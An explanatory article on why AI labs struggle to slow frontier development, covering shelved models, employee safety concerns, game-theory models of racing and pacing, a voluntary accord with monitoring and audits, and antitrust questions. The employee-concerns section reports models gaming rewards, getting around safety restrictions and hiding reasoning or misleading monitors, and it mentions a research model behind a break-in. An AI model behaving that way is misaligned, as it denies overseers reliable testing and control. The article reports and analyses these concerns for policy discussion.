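Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have cost OpenAI more revenue than the weak debut of GPT-6.2 did. Astra would probably have been on sale in October and November, so its absence better fits the timing of OpenAI's flat run rate.

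By a rough calculation, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have lost OpenAI about $850 million in revenue over the two months to the end of November, or 10% of its revenue in that time. This assumes that if OpenAI had released the model, its run rate would have grown by 10% a month, from $50 billion to $60.5 billion. Anthropic's run rate grew by about a quarter between August and the end of October, or somewhat less than 10% a month. The estimate is probably too high, because it attributes the whole shortfall to shelving the model and assumes OpenAI would have grown slightly faster than Anthropic.

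In June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, which makes the case an imperfect comparison with a voluntary pause. The suspension annoyed cybersecurity and technology customers and came just as the company was trying to expand access. Anthropic's revenue still rose by about 46% from the second quarter to the third. But the suspension was short and the company had older models to sell, so a long one might have hurt it much more.

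All these figures have serious limits. The run rates are unaudited, and new prices and products also affected sales during the same months. The figures cover fewer than ten cases, from three companies, in a market that was growing very fast. In a shrinking market, a lab that lost a few weeks might not recover its customers so easily.

The delays are good evidence that a leading lab can hold back one model, or stop some of its training for a week or two, without losing its market position. They offer little evidence about a six-month pause, because no lab has tried one.

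### What employees told Axios

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

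One of the employees' two main technical concerns was that reinforcement learning can teach a model to earn rewards by cheating, including by getting around safety restrictions. The other was that some of the strongest models appeared to hide their reasoning or give misleading explanations to the people monitoring them. If so, testing becomes less reliable as models become more capable.

Some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

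More than two dozen sources show that the debate is real, but not how many employees share the concern. Anthropic alone has about 5,300 staff, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Outsiders also can't test the unreleased models. The companies' actions partly support the report, since OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic paused general releases six days after the report came out.

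Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price before trading opened on the day of the report. The fall may have had another cause, so it isn't good evidence that investors punish a lab for admitting doubts about safety.

### What private use would do to the race

One option in the debate was for companies to use their strongest models only internally. This would remove the pressure to launch a particular model before a rival does, but it wouldn't necessarily slow AI development.

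Suppose an unreleased model lets a lab's researchers do three months of work in two. If the lab uses the model only internally for a year, its researchers get 18 months of work done. The public sees no new flagship and may think the lab has paused, although its research is moving faster than before.

A lab can also give an internal model far more compute than most customers could afford. Parekh calculated that one Anthropic research run used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, roughly ten times what a $200-a-month plan allows in the same time. The plan's limit is an outside estimate, but a moderate error in it wouldn't change the conclusion.

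A lab would find it hard to keep all its new models private for long, because it needs their revenue to pay for compute. It would more likely sell smaller or restricted models and keep the strongest for research. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* described a similar idea of offering advanced systems through business, scientific and mathematical applications without releasing their full capabilities.

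Keeping the newest models for private use could also widen the gap between American and Chinese developers, if Chinese labs depend on distilling American models as much as American labs claim.

The effect on American rivals is less certain. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, teams took fewer risks when none of them knew any team's capability, including its own. But a lab that keeps a model private knows how capable it is and has to guess about its rivals. It might relax because it sees no rival close behind, or hurry because it imagines a rival's secret model is better than its own.

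Zuckerberg has criticised labs for "training more advanced models, and then not even releasing them", which he called "quite dangerous" (The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*). He argues that safety comes from giving many people access, so that defenders have the same tools as attackers. Wider access would also help Meta, which has had weaker models than OpenAI and Anthropic. But he has a point that keeping models private would concentrate power in a few companies and give outsiders fewer chances to find the models' faults.

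Keeping a model private doesn't protect the public from it, as Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged to Axios. For example, the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in had no customers.

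## Why labs find it hard to slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and use game theory to work out why labs that would all prefer to slow down might keep racing.

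### What the labs and their employees have promised

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within a day, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

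The employees wrote that society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). They weren't asking for an immediate slowdown, and signing the letter did not commit anyone to use that option.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He wanted labs to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, though he expected progress to "still seem fast". According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, he gave two reasons: AI was speeding up the development of more AI, and the July attack on Hugging Face had shown that the industry's safeguards were inadequate.

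He proposed that labs first admit independent evaluators, that labs in democratic countries then coordinate their pace, and that countries including China eventually do the same. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed variations of the proposal within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

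On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

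The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It doesn't limit how fast companies may develop AI or require them to publish their audit results.

By December, Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators, and METR had studied how fast the company was developing AI. It is less clear what the other signatories have done, partly because they can keep their audits private.

### Stopping only if a rival stops

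In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish, whatever the other does. A lab in that game would keep racing even if it were certain its rivals would stop. Hassabis and Amodei said they would prefer to stop in that case, so their problem is not a prisoner's dilemma.

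*Racing to Ruin* models two identical firms that advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's improves. Developing the technology also risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends on how advanced the leading firm is, and it disappears once both firms stop development. They can then keep selling what they have already built.

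A firm that continues development for a moment longer increases its future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. It continues whatever its rival does until the risk outweighs the gain. After that, it prefers to stop, but only if its rival stops too, because otherwise it would fall behind while the danger remained.

One of the paper's numerical examples shows this. Suppose that its unit of time is a year. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at 25% a year. The firm discounts future profits at 10% a year. Racing gives a 63% chance of disaster within a year. The formulas then give these values for one firm, as multiples of its current annual profit:

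| | Rival stops now | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stops now | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Firm never stops | 1.7 | 1.2 |

A firm does far better by stopping than by racing if its rival also stops, but slightly better by racing if its rival never stops. Both firms may therefore race and receive a payoff of 1.2 each, although they could have received 10 each by stopping.

### Why a rival has to see the stop

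If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both will stop. Suppose Firm A stops as soon as the risk of continuing exceeds the gain. Firm B sees this and knows that A will not start again, so B's best choice is to stop too. A can predict this, so it can safely stop first.

Rivalry can still lead the firms to take on more risk before they stop. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms that always split the market equally stop when the rate of disaster reaches 0.3 a year. If customers favour the more advanced firm, the two may continue until the rate reaches 0.8.

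Labs can see when a rival doesn't launch a model, but they can't easily tell whether it has stopped training one. *Racing to Ruin* represents this as a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. During that delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and the danger continues.

In the first numerical example, a firm's payoff depends on the average delay and on who stops first:

| Average delay | Firm stops first | Rival stops first |
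|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| 1 year | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 20 years | 1.1 | 2.3 |

Racing forever is worth 1.2, so stopping first is worthwhile unless the average delay exceeds 15 years. In this example, delay alone would rarely make the firms race forever. But each would rather the other stopped first, so both may continue for a while after the risk exceeds the gain. When the delay is short, a firm gains little by waiting, so neither waits long.

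### Distrust between rivals

Distrust can keep firms racing even when news reaches them quickly. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival may be "crazy", meaning that the rival will never stop. A lab could rationally behave this way because it thinks the danger is small. Zuckerberg, for example, suggested in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown.

With an average delay of two years, a firm in the example will stop first only if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance its rival is willing to stop. If both firms put that chance below about 9%, they race until a disaster happens. Between those two levels, they might agree to stop on the same date, but they might also race forever.

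These percentages are low because the assumed danger is high. If the rate of disaster is 0.6 a year instead of 1, a firm needs to be 38% confident in its rival before it will stop first. Firms that see a moderate danger therefore need more trust in their rivals than firms that see an extreme one.

Faster detection can also make an agreement harder to reach. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that the other is willing to stop. If a firm takes three years on average to find out whether the other has stopped, they can agree to stop on the same date. If it takes one year, the agreement fails, because each firm would rather keep going until it has checked that the other stopped. If it takes less than about seven months, a firm is willing to stop first.

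### When a slower pace can last

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping is permanent, but the labs that paused training in 2026 later resumed it, and Amodei proposed slowing down rather than stopping. The model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is closer to this situation because its two firms can change their speed at any time.

In this model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, which is slower than a firm's top speed in developing AI. A disaster is possible only when the leading firm's technology is too advanced for current safety knowledge. Two firms are "pacing" if both advance exactly as fast as safety knowledge.

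The outcome depends on whether the danger outweighs the profit from going faster. Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. The units are arbitrary, but the model gives three possibilities:

| Rate of disaster when technology is ahead of safety | Result |
|---|---|
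| Below 0.5 | Firms race |
| 0.5 to 1 | Firms may either race or pace |
| Above 1 | Pacing can last, but constant racing can't |

When the risk of disaster is below 0.5, the firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together. Racing makes them advance twice as fast, which adds 0.5 to the growth rate of each firm's profits, more than the risk takes away. When the risk is above 1, it is so great that a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

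In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can make that happen alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader slows down, its rival catches up without slowing, and the leader then starts racing again. The leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. Even this small loss is enough to deter a firm that cares only about profit.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier because a firm gives up less speed to stay level with it. If safety knowledge advances at 80% of full speed, the thresholds fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. But if safety knowledge is already far behind, the leader may keep racing because waiting for it to catch up would take too long.

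### Hidden models

A lab can use a model internally for months before its rivals learn what the model can do. Fudenberg and Koh find that this delay makes pacing harder in the middle range, because a firm that breaks the agreement can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

In the example, if the rate of disaster is 0.9, pacing can last as long as firms keep new models hidden for no more than 0.61 units of time. If the rate is 0.7, the limit falls to 0.20, so lowering the rate by less than a quarter cuts the limit to about a third. Above a rate of 1, pacing can last however long firms hide new models, though racing always remains possible when models are hidden.

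Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed keeping the strongest models for internal use, which would make a joint slowdown harder to verify. Outside evaluators could help if they were allowed to tell rivals or a regulator what they had seen. The Accord allows audits to stay private, but private audits would not help a rival decide whether it was safe to slow down.

### One lab's restraint compared with a common rule

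In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan estimates how much faster labs develop AI when they race. His model covers the period between AI that can do machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs choose how much of their compute to use for making models more capable. They use another 5% of their compute for safety research and the rest to serve customers.

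Gan compares racing with a common rule that gives every lab the same research share, chosen to maximize their combined payoff.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows down alone | 0.06% for that lab, 35% for its rivals | – | 57% |
| Common rule that adds at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
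| Common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lab has three reasons to go faster than the common rule would allow. It prefers to be paid sooner. It ignores the harm its speed could do to the other labs. Above all, it wants to win the commercial prize for leading the industry. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals, who are level with each other, has a 55% chance of winning that prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

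If only one of three labs follows a rule to slow down, the other two can still cause a catastrophe that ruins all three. Those two slow down a little in response, but the total reduction in danger is only 27% of what it would be if all three followed the rule. A voluntary promise to follow the rule doesn't solve the problem, because each lab could then gain by speeding up again.

### What audits do without a speed limit

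Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord. The Accord lets labs choose their own speed, so a lab gains as much as before by getting ahead, and the race doesn't slow down.

Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. But in the model, if every lab raises safety work from 5% to 25% of its compute, the labs also raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule on speed, the same amount of safety work would reduce it to 4%.

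The model probably exaggerates how much labs would speed up. Labs that use 25% of their compute for safety and 75% for research have none left for customers, but they lose no money in the model because it leaves out the revenue they earn along the way. Real labs need that revenue to pay for their chips, so they couldn't divert all their compute to safety and research.

### How far to trust the numbers

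The 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18 months are both assumptions, which Gan took from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs would put half their compute into research, then adjusted the strength of competition until the model produced that result, so the model isn't evidence that competition is this strong in reality.

If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule reduces that chance to 3.8%. Labs still race too fast, but competition for the prize explains less of the difference. If the chance of catastrophe under racing is below about 12%, or the whole period is shorter than about 13 months, no level of competition in the model produces the assumed race.

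The 69 months also depend on how much safety researchers can learn while they wait. In the model, labs under the common rule almost stop developing more capable AI systems, while safety knowledge keeps growing at the same rate. Waiting would achieve less if researchers need new systems to learn how to make them safe. If safety knowledge didn't grow at all, labs in the model wouldn't slow development, whether they were racing or following the common rule.

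In the model, a rule that applies to every lab reduces the danger more than one lab's restraint does, because it also slows the labs that would otherwise keep racing. The direction of this result is more convincing than its size.

### The antitrust problem

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint slowdown by rival labs could violate the act as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, according to Holland & Knight.

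Suppose two labs agree not to release a new flagship model for six months. They may want the time for safety tests, but they also avoid competing with each other's new models. Customers have to wait for a better model, and may pay more for the old ones in the meantime. A court could find it hard to separate the safety benefit from the commercial one.

In his September essay, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development, according to Miller. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" but supported talks between labs about safety.

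Labs already have some legal protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts weigh the benefits of certain research ventures and technical standards work against their harm to competition. The law firm Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial and warns that a pacing agreement could expose companies to private lawsuits and disputes over trade secrets.

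A narrow exemption could let labs discuss training speed and safety tests but not prices, customers or wages. Gan supports a similar distinction but doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless. The distinction is hard to maintain because a lab that knows when its rivals will release next models can set its own prices with more confidence.

A lab can pause on its own without an exemption, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in the summer of 2026. Labs can also share safety research without agreeing on when to release their models. But neither step would give a lab the assurance that Hassabis and Amodei wanted in January, that its rivals would slow down too.

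### Rules set by government

A government could avoid much of the antitrust problem by setting the limits itself, because the labs wouldn't have to agree on them. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He wanted the requirement to go beyond Trump's executive order on AI.

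In September, he argued that regulating every American frontier company was the most effective way to slow development because it would cover those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Such regulation would address the distrust that *Racing to Ruin* describes, at least between American labs, because a lab could slow down without guessing whether its rivals were willing to do the same.

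Mandatory testing would not necessarily slow development, however. It would delay a release only if a model failed or if testing took longer than the lab had planned, and the lab could keep training its next model while it waited. A rule that limited the speed of development would have to cover training or internal use as well as public release.

The companies that signed the Accord accepted that turning its steps into law might eventually make sense. Such a law would make the audits compulsory but let each lab choose how fast to develop AI. A law that limited speed would have to overcome Trump's opposition to slowing AI, and it would not bind Chinese developers.

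### Whether the calls serve the labs

Critics say a slowdown would protect the companies that are already ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares on the stock market when Amodei made his proposal. Alberto mentioned a more cynical reading, that Amodei's essay was marketing for the listing.

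The listing may have affected when Amodei published the essay, but it doesn't explain his views well. He had called for testing and regulation at the US Senate in 2023, three years before Anthropic went public. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models eleven days after its shares began trading. If the company had cared about safety only as a way to sell shares, it would have had less reason to pause releases after the listing.

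Hassabis and Musk also supported versions of the proposal, even though Alberto considered their companies well behind Anthropic and OpenAI. A slowdown that kept the labs in their current order would not obviously help them, but one that slowed the leaders more might, so their support doesn't prove that their motives were unselfish.

The American Conservative argued in an opinion article that the proposal would create a cartel because new companies couldn't afford to follow strict rules. A law covering only frontier companies would spare most small ones, but it would still make it harder for a small company to become a frontier lab, and new frontier labs are the kind of competition Anthropic has most reason to fear.

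A joint slowdown looks more self-interested than a pause by one lab. A lab that pauses alone risks losing customers to rivals, but if all the labs slow down together, each can sell its existing models for longer and spend less on replacing them. Cheap Chinese models would limit these gains.

Amodei's choice of evaluators has also drawn criticism. The American Conservative said that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, so this connection is indirect. The magazine also said that Anthropic had hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which would give Accenture a more obvious reason than METR has to avoid upsetting Anthropic.

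Independent funding would remove that conflict, but rivals would also need to see what the evaluators found. Some of what Anthropic redacted from METR's report may have been legitimate trade secrets, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down couldn't check the redacted parts.
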